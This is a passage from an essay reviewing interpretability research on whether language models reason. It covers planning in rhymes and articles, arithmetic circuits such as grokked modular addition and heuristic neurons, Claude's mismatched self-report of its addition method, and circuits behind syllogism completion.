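The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features active before phrases such as "like a", which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. This is evidence for the second condition.

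It is harder to say how often Claude does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these lines lead up to the word well, such as "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which followed a first line about moonlight. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, the "green" injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing prepares for the last word. The 70% includes both kinds of line, so it measures forward planning. The evidence for backward planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku consists of a few good examples.

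*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives another example, using the Jacobian lens to find the planned word. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead, so the word before the rhyme changed too.

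The model may not have chosen "morning" in order to reach "light". The researchers made the swap at every position, so the direction for "light" was also present where the model chose "morning". Because the two words often occur together, that direction might simply have made "morning" more likely, as it might make "bright" more likely, without any step that works out what should come before the rhyme. The poetry experiment also failed to replicate on Qwen 3.6 27B. As with the arithmetic experiment, the failure is weak evidence about Claude, but it leaves this result without independent support.

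### Why "accountant" needs "an"

Grammar provides a cleaner test of whether a planned word acts through an intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". The article comes before the noun, but the model can't properly choose between "a" and "an" without some information about the noun.

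All five models did well when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong, the larger of the middle two did better than the smaller, and the largest model was right more than 80% of the time. Overall accuracy would have hidden this difference, because 353 of the 458 examples required "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would have scored 77%.

The small models seem able to work out the answer even when they fail. In a similar task, the models completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the right continuation is "is 1". Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result didn't influence the verb that came before it.

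Using transcoders, the researchers found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. They then intervened on these features in two ways:

- Where a model had answered correctly, they removed the features. This lowered the probability of "an" but had almost no effect when the answer was "a".
- Where a model had answered incorrectly, they multiplied the features by five. This made "an" much more likely where it was correct, and again had almost no effect on the "a" cases. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

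The difference between the articles makes sense if models use "a" by default. The noun then matters only when it requires "an", and a model can get most articles right without planning, so correct output is a poor guide to how often these models plan.

In the "an" experiments, most of the noun features' effect on the article passes through other features, which the circuits suggest are features for saying "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features again while freezing all the other features at their usual values, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. Removing the noun features now did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. The test addresses a simpler explanation, in which the noun features promote the article directly. Every feature adds a vector to the residual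 stream, and the vector for "accountant" might happen to point partly in the direction that promotes "an". If something else made both articles likely after "is", this would be enough to produce the right one, with no step in between. The "morning light" experiment lacks a test of this kind.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so writing "an" would start that word, not prepare for it. The interventions gave similar results for "is 1", where this explanation is less plausible because "is 1" isn't a fixed phrase.

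The models didn't plan consistently, though. In a Spanish version of the task, in which the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model correctly chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. The models had few features for the coming noun, and changing those features made little difference. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with the common ones, rather than having a single planning mechanism.

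### Looking back for the rhyme

When Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets, the largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly by the method that Lindsey and colleagues had expected but not found in Claude. For example, given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It wrote the first half of this line with little sign of a plan. Then features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the features for the sound "-ayed".

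When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is evidence that these models plan ahead.

A test for backward planning used two versions of the second line, the original and the one written during the intervention, each with its last word removed. The model had to supply that word while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the version written during the intervention had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more often when completing that version. It found the rhyme about equally often with both.

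But in a few couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model began the phrase "in the night". Amplifying such features while the models continued ordinary stories sometimes produced complete phrases like "had a recurring dream", more often in the larger models. This looks like planning a few words ahead.

### A study that found planning everywhere

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models, and report evidence of both forward and backward planning in all of them. They steered each model from one rhyme to another with the vector

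$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ is the average activation at the end of first lines that rhyme with A, and $\bar{x}_B$ is the same for B. They added the vector at a single token. One first line ended with "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

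To measure backward planning, they removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word without steering. Suppose the first line ended in "brick" and the second was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model still writes "trick" after "enduring every", the rest of the second line must lead to the rhyme, because the model can no longer see "brick". All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

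This conflicts with the couplet results for Qwen-3, but perhaps less than it seems. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the researchers were still steering the model towards a rhyme when it chose the last word. That steering might make the model end almost any line with a rhyming word, whether or not the word suits the line, so the test could miss cases where the model had prepared for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues did not steer the model at that point, so their test is probably better for deciding whether a line leads to its rhyme.

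The test doesn't measure how early the preparation starts. A model could pass even if it looked back for the rhyme only four words from the end, just before writing "bathed in a golden". Maar and colleagues found something like this in Gemma2 9B. In the four couplets they analysed, two attention heads recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they influenced the output only at certain points, usually near the end. Both teams could therefore be right about couplets if most open models prepare the last few words of a line rather than the whole line.

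Steering worked in all 23 models at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. This result is also hard to interpret, because changing the state at "wing" to resemble the state at "night" may only change the rhyme information that the model retrieves later. A model that used the rhyme only when choosing the final word would respond in the same way as one that had planned the line from the start. Steering at the line break is more informative. The line break has no sound of its own, so any information there about the rhyme must have come from earlier tokens. Steering there had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

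Maar and colleagues also steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and the article changed to match in all 23. This is weaker evidence than the "accountant" experiment because their steering vector contains everything that differs on average between questions about eyes and questions about hearts, which could include the upcoming article as well as the noun.

### What happens at the line break

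In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared how well a rhyme can be read at the line break with how well it can be changed there. They studied fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first word after it. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and in ordinary text a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore seem to put information at the line break that is specific to verse.

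They then patched in activations from a run with a different rhyme. For example, the model read "She felt a sudden sense of fright", but its activations at one token came from a run in which the line ended in "fear". When the patch worked, the second line ended in "appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
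|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. The other models also had it there but kept taking the rhyme from the last word. This is the same problem as with the counting model, but in networks that rhyme fairly well. The information may be at the line break only because attention copied it there.

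In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the line break redirected up to 63% of rhymes. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but stopped working at around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the line break started to work. If the later layers had still been reading the rhyme from the last word, patching it there should still have changed the output. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break and then use that copy.

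Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ran the original poem with only the state at the last word replaced, and recorded these heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the unaltered poem and inserted only those outputs. This redirected 57% of rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

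These results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. Maar and colleagues' steering results for the same model make the figure more credible. But Ma and Rui measured which rhyme the model reached, not whether the rest of the line led up to it. They established forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. What they found at the line break may represent only a sound that the last word must match, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku the features there represented particular words.

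The position of an intervention also led to a correction in another replication. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, Jacopin suppressed Gemma's features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. This raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46% at the final token of the prompt and had no effect at any other token.

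The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. In July 2026 Jacopin withdrew that part of the claim because further experiments showed that the line break has no causal effect in either model. The final token of the prompt comes immediately before the rhyme, so $k$ is 1. Injecting a word at that token can show that a feature controls the next word, but not that the model chose the word in advance.

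### Choosing a word and making a plan

Planning ordinarily means working out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Hanna and Ameisen start from this idea, but their two conditions require less. A model meets them if it settles on a later word and that word influences the text the model writes before it. The model doesn't have to compare several ways of reaching the word, or drop the word if no good line leads to it.

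The experiments on the "rabbit" couplet don't establish that the model compared "rabbit" with "habit". Both words were active at the line break, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, which is consistent with a comparison. But the sound of "grab it" could have activated both words, and the mention of a carrot could have favoured "rabbit", without the model representing what kind of line either word would need.

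Maar and colleagues say that language models plausibly do a simpler, "heuristic" kind of planning, and compare it to human speech. People are often bad at planning, yet they prepare words ahead of time as they talk. Maar and colleagues also discuss an objection by Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. This is a serious objection to the idea that a single forward pass contains an open-ended search. It is much weaker against the idea that a model prepares one word, because that probably takes only a few steps.

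Most of these results are probably better described as preparation than as planning. An English speaker who says "an accountant" has also settled on the noun before saying the article, and few people would call that making a plan. But whether a model is reasoning depends less on this label than on how its intermediate steps affect one another. In the "accountant" experiment, the description leads to the noun, the noun leads to the article, and changing the state for the noun changes the article. This is reasoning in the working sense, with about as few steps as getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The "rabbit" couplet probably qualifies as well, though fewer experiments support it. The case is weakest for models that look up a sound only near the end of a line.

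Training may help explain why longer plans are rare in the open models. During pretraining, a model receives the correct next token whatever it predicted. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so failing to plan makes it wrong on only one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own output, could create more pressure to plan. They also found that planning increased with model size. The lack of long-range planning in a model with 14 billion weights is therefore only weak evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 lack it too.

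### Chess and Sokoban

Testing whether a model compares alternatives is easier in games. The value of a chess move depends on the positions that can follow it, which the rules determine. A researcher can choose a position in which the best move now depends on a particular move two turns later, alter the network's internal state that represents the later move, and check whether the network still makes the first one. Poems don't allow as precise a test because countless lines could lead to "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether a context licenses one word in particular.

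Ma and Rui cite 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues as mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. They also cite research on transformers trained to play Othello, which represent the state of the board in a form that experimenters can alter. Look-ahead would need a representation of the current board as a starting point, but a network could also use one to choose moves by rules of thumb.

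In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a player who doesn't think ahead soon gets stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent network trained on this game. Such a network repeatedly feeds its state back into itself. Jacopin says that they identified "path channels" in the network in 2024 and "plan extension kernels", the weights that extend a plan, in 2025. A mechanism that builds a route is closer to planning in the ordinary sense than a feature for a rhyme is, because a route consists of several actions in order.

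But the Sokoban network was trained on a task that rewards planning, and its recurrence lets it keep working on a plan before it moves. Its success makes it more plausible that neural networks can learn to plan, but doesn't show that a language model plans in a single forward pass. A comparable experiment on a language model would need a problem in which only one first step works, because of an obstacle that comes up several steps later. If the model finds that step by looking ahead, changing its representation of the obstacle should make it choose a different first step.

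## Does the network apply a general rule or many shortcuts?

A network that turns 21 into 42 partway through a calculation could be applying a doubling rule that covers every number, or using shortcuts that cover the numbers in its training data. Arithmetic is well suited to testing which, because everyone agrees on the correct rule and an experimenter can always write problems the network wasn't trained on.

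### A small network that adds by rotating

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 on a 113-hour clock. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs, or 30%.

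The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone first noticed it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

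Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, with a full circle standing for 113, and adds the angles. For a number $a$ the angle is $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

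$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

For 55 + 71, using $k = 1$ for simplicity, the angles are 175.2° and 226.2°. Their cosines are −0.997 and −0.692, and their sines are 0.083 and −0.722. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.75, and the second gives a sine of about 0.66. The angle with that cosine and sine is 41.4°, which is the angle for 13. This is the correct answer, since 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than 113.

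One slow circle isn't precise enough, because the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 13. The network Nanda and colleagues analysed used five faster circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. Each fast circle also gives some wrong answers a score close to 1. For example, 21 scores 0.998 at $k = 14$, but −0.99 at $k = 35$. If all five circles counted equally, 13 would total 5, 21 would total about 1.4, and 12 and 14 would each total about −2.

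The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made its predictions considerably worse, and removing everything else made them better. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 MLP neurons with formulas fitted to those neurons left its accuracy unchanged.

They could also watch the rule develop. Between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network's performance hardly changed on either the training pairs or new ones, but it relied more and more on the five frequencies. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. Someone who tested only its answers at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had just memorised the training pairs, although the circuit for rotation was nearly complete.

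This is one of the clearest cases of a learned general rule found inside a network. But the network performed only this task, and it didn't grok without weight decay or a similar pressure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that changing the training settings can lead small networks to learn different circuits for the same task. However, the trigonometric method isn't limited to transformers that read number tokens, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both grokking and the same identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images.

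### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four of these models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, do arithmetic and found no method as tidy as rotation.

The researchers gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used patching to find the neurons that most affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each later layer, 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the two numbers are the same.

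Several neurons together can determine the answer, though no single one does. Suppose the neuron for 150 to 180 is active along with one for answers that end in 8 and one for answers between 140 and 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer. Real neurons raise the scores of some answers without strictly excluding the rest. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table.

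Ablation supports the claim that the model relies on these neurons to solve the problems. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Across copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign of a late switch from one method to another.

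The study has two limitations. The researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, so they could have missed a pattern that people don't find natural. These models also encode 226 as a single token, which makes column arithmetic awkward because the digits aren't separate. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

### Numbers on a helix

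Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that all three add by a form of rotation. For numbers from 0 to 99, they found that the vector for a number $a$ is close to

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

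where there is one cosine and one sine for each period $T$, and the matrix $C$ places the result in the residual stream. The shape is a kind of helix, which moves along a line as it goes around four circles. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 6 and 9 on it, and adding them gives 5. The circle with period 2 shows that the answer is odd. The circle with period 100 gives 95, and the line distinguishes 95 from 195.

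To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, researchers ran the model on a problem with one number changed, then patched in a state for the original number. Patching in the model's own state raised the score of the original answer by 8.3, and patching in a state built from the formula raised it by 7.2. The formula for $a + b$ also fitted the activations well at the final position, where the model produces its answer.

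However, the researchers couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a + b$. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities, but say that rotation might be only one of several methods in these models. The formula also captured less of what the models use in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

The two accounts describe largely the same networks and probably overlap more than the titles suggest. For example, a neuron that reads from the circle with period 10 can respond to every sum that ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark see that neuron as part of a rotation, while Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic about last digits. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of the mechanism, since many other heuristics, such as those for ranges, also contribute. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*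 (2026) still describes how language models do arithmetic as an open question.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a mixture of methods for addition. In their attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer. It includes a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths favour 95.

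The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as most schoolchildren do, but it gets the tens differently. A child adds 3, 5 and the carried 1. The graph contains no carry. Instead, the estimate of 92 makes the model favour 95 over 85.

The feature for 6 + 9 handles only one kind of digit pair, but it is active in very different texts. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The citation doesn't mention addition, so the model had to determine that a sum was needed and find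 the numbers for it, and a phrase memorised from text about arithmetic would not have helped it do that.

### The method Claude described

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums in a single pass.

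The mismatch is good evidence that a model's description of its method can be independent of the method. Claude would presumably have described carrying however it had added, so the description can't support the claim that it carries. For the same reason, a model's report that it had only guessed would be poor evidence that it had.

Claude may still have been reasoning when it did the sum. Reaching an answer and reporting how one reached it are different abilities, and a system could have only the first. Lindsey and colleagues treat the example as a lack of insight, and it doesn't show that Claude was trying to mislead anyone.

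The claim about the real method comes from a graph, and these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's computation. The two paths exist, but the graph might omit another path that carries digits.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way of ranking these mechanisms. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects:

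- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for descriptions and pictures of the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can also involve keeping track of change, as a transformer trained on Othello does when discs change colour.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule that generates them. A compact circuit takes the place of the memorised cases.

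The rotation network is their main example of the highest tier, because it replaced thousands of stored sums with one procedure that also works for sums it hadn't stored. They don't put the circuit that completes repeated sequences in that tier, because it doesn't embody a principle that connects facts.

A model that reaches a higher tier still uses mechanisms from the lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, vary greatly in sophistication, and rarely interact. Part of their evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the weights that matter only for a few inputs suppressed word-for-word recitation but largely spared logical reasoning. Even the Othello network seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the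 last few moves of a game, possibly because simpler rules are good enough by then.

Beckmann and Queloz see this mainly as a problem of trust, because a correct answer could come from a unifying principle or from many shallow rules.

### Is generality the difference?

Generality is neither sufficient nor necessary for reasoning, so we can't equate reasoning with the highest tier and call everything below it pattern completion. The repeated-sequence circuit is general but doesn't amount to reasoning. Getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin can count as reasoning because the second step depends on the result of the first, even though Claude uses two particular facts and no principle that unifies them.

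Generality matters more as evidence. Memory is enough to explain the success of a network that solves only problems it has seen, but a network that solves many new problems must be getting the answers from something in the problems themselves.

By this standard, the bag of heuristics is quite far from a lookup table. About half a million addition problems have answers between 0 and 1,000, the range Nikankin and colleagues used for Llama3-8B. If each of the 3,200 neurons they examined for addition stored one sum, together they would cover less than 1% of those problems. A neuron can contribute to more than one stored answer, so this count isn't proof. But the neurons respond to patterns that many problems share, as a system must in order to handle new ones.

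The heuristics also produce intermediate results. "The answer ends in 5" and "the answer is near 92" each follow, at least approximately, from the two numbers. The answer depends on both, and they are still steps in a procedure even though the network computes them in parallel.

### When shortcuts add up to a rule

The argument from "many heuristics" to "no reasoning" assumes that a collection of heuristics can't itself be an algorithm, which is false. Let $s$ be the true sum, $d$ its last digit and $e$ an estimate that is off by less than 5:

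$$s \equiv d \pmod{10}, \qquad |e - s| < 5$$

Two different whole numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so they can't both be less than 5 away from $e$. The answer is the only whole number that ends in $d$ and is that close to $e$. With $d = 5$ and $e = 92$, it has to be 95. Neither shortcut is enough alone, but together they always give the right answer if the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 off.

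The rotation network is fairly similar. Each of its five circles only weakly singles out the answer, and the network adds up their contributions. It looks more principled because all five follow the same formula. The heuristics in Llama3-8B have no known formula in common, and they are less reliable. Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although they had expected it to fail where few applied. On the problems it got wrong, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

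People use shortcuts too. Someone who rejects 36 + 59 = 94 because an even number plus an odd number can't be even has used a heuristic and has also reasoned. Beckmann and Queloz accept the comparison but point out that people can notice when a heuristic is failing and look for a simpler principle to replace it. I think this advantage is a reason to rank some reasoning above other reasoning, but that it is too demanding as a condition for reasoning at all, since most people do most of their sums without it.

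What the heuristics do show is that these models don't use the schoolbook algorithm, and that nothing guarantees their answers.

### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a bag of heuristics resembles a rule only on the kinds of problems covered in training. Column addition, by contrast, works for numbers of any length. A model that has learned shortcuts for common problems should fail on uncommon ones, and it should be sensitive to changes that make no difference to the arithmetic.

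As a prediction about whole systems, this has held up poorly, as the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP show. But such systems can write out their working, so the proofs are weak evidence about what happens in a single forward pass.

The sceptic has better evidence from smaller models doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. GPT-J got only 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's two-digit additions right, and all three models they tested did worse on larger numbers. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. A model could solve a calculation in one format and fail in another.

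Their explanation still favours generality. The neurons that mattered most overlapped across the three formats. Copying the shared neurons' activations from a successful run into a failed run with the same numbers corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The researchers conclude that the formats use one circuit, which the failed runs had activated wrongly. But these neurons are in the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer, so copying their activations may simply have copied the answer. The experiment shows that the formats share machinery for producing a result, but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed. A sceptic can fairly object that a rule independent of wording shouldn't need copied activations to work.

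The most useful evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from much longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. There are nearly $10^{30}$ such problems, so the model can't have memorised them. It writes the answer from left to right, which means that it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues express what the columns to the right contribute as a continuous quantity:

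$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{j}}, \qquad c_p = \lfloor \Phi_p \rfloor$$

$r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of position $p$, and $c_p$ is the carry into position $p$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. For the hundreds digit, $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, as in the correct answer, 651.

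In the model's final layer, states with the same column sum lay along a path in order of $\Phi$, and the mistakes clustered between the stable points on that path. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with noise and then rounds the estimate down. If the true value is 0.98, a small overestimate passes 1, and the digit comes out one too high.

This account rests mostly on reading activations just before the output, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the carry signal in this way. The researchers also inferred the faulty carries by assuming that the model usually adds each column correctly, though they checked that assumption. Still, Qwen's mistakes are informative because they depend on how close a sum is to a carry, which is where one would expect a general but imprecise method to go wrong. GPT-4's mistakes in counting letters depended instead on how common a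 number is in text.

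## Does a circuit that yields valid conclusions follow logic?

Any procedure that reliably gives the correct sum is adding, so a set of shortcuts can be a method of addition. Validity is harder to establish this way because it is a relation between premises and a conclusion, and a network could output a conclusion that follows from the premises without responding to anything that makes it follow. After finding the circuit behind a valid conclusion, researchers therefore still have to work out what the circuit responds to.

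The best-known attempt concerns syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal." Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights, completes them. They replaced the words with random letters, so that knowledge about men or mortality couldn't help. A typical prompt was "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The valid completion is C, and the tempting wrong one is the middle term, B, which both premises share. They scored the model by

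$$\delta = \text{logit}(C) - \text{logit}(B)$$

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The model was right whenever $\delta$ was positive, so guessing between the two letters would be right half the time.

### Suppressing the middle term

Kim and colleagues used two kinds of patching. In the first, they started with prompts like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and changed the second B to a letter that appeared nowhere else, such as D. The premises then no longer connect, and B becomes the right completion. They copied internal states from the run on the original prompt into the run on the changed one to see which states moved the model back towards C. In the second kind, they changed all the letters but still scored the original B and C, which helped them find the attention heads that carry particular letters to the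 end of the prompt.

They describe a process with four phases:

1. Some early heads detect that "all A are" has appeared before and copy what came next, so the model initially leans towards B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11, working at the position of C, attends to the second B and lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, along with information about C, and the prediction shifts from B to C.

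To check the third phase, they calculated the effect of that head's weights on all 26 letters. Attending to a letter generally lowered that letter's score.

Removing the circuit's heads hurt performance on the letter prompts. Keeping them while replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages restored it completely. The circuit also worked when numbers replaced the letters and when "Each ... is" replaced "All ... are". Kim and colleagues call the process error correction and say it differs from the reasoning of human experts, who apply abstract rules.

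With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true. It couldn't restore performance on arguments like "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." The subject of the argument shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond", yet changing it lowered the model's preference for the right word by 0.66 on average, with a wide spread. With letters, the average change was zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads, which carry knowledge of the world, contaminate the circuit.

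### Fifteen valid forms

They also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. It was necessary and sufficient in the four forms on which GPT-2 Medium was right at least 60% of the time. They conclude that models learn reasoning mechanisms that transfer between forms.

The accuracy figures suggest the weaker conclusion that the same heads may be useful in all four successful forms without carrying out the same inference. The model scored 67% on the original form but 43% on "Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore, some A are", where the same chain of terms leads to C. On "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are", it scored 4%, so it nearly always chose B. The other three successful forms all begin with a premise like "Some B are A", so "A are" hasn't appeared earlier. Without that repetition to bias the model towards B, the circuit has less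 to correct.

The comparison with other models has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns of suppression in Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, but Llama was right on every letter prompt and Pythia on only 30% of them. What the two models share therefore isn't enough to produce valid conclusions reliably.

Because all 15 forms are valid, these tests also can't show whether the circuit would avoid an invalid conclusion. GPT-2 Medium chose C 84% of the time after "Some B are A. All B are C. Therefore, some A are", which is valid. If "some" becomes "all" throughout, C no longer follows. For example, all dogs are animals and all dogs are mammals, but not all animals are mammals. A circuit that followed logic would not favour C here, but the circuit as described still should, because B is still repeated and C still comes after it.

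### Copying text and avoiding repeated names

Critics have argued that even simpler machinery can produce valid conclusions by accident. They consider a model with only two circuits, both of which researchers have found in real networks. One, the circuit for repeated sequences, copies whatever followed a token the last time it appeared. The other suppresses repeated names, so after "Maria and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", it favours "Maria", which has occurred only once.

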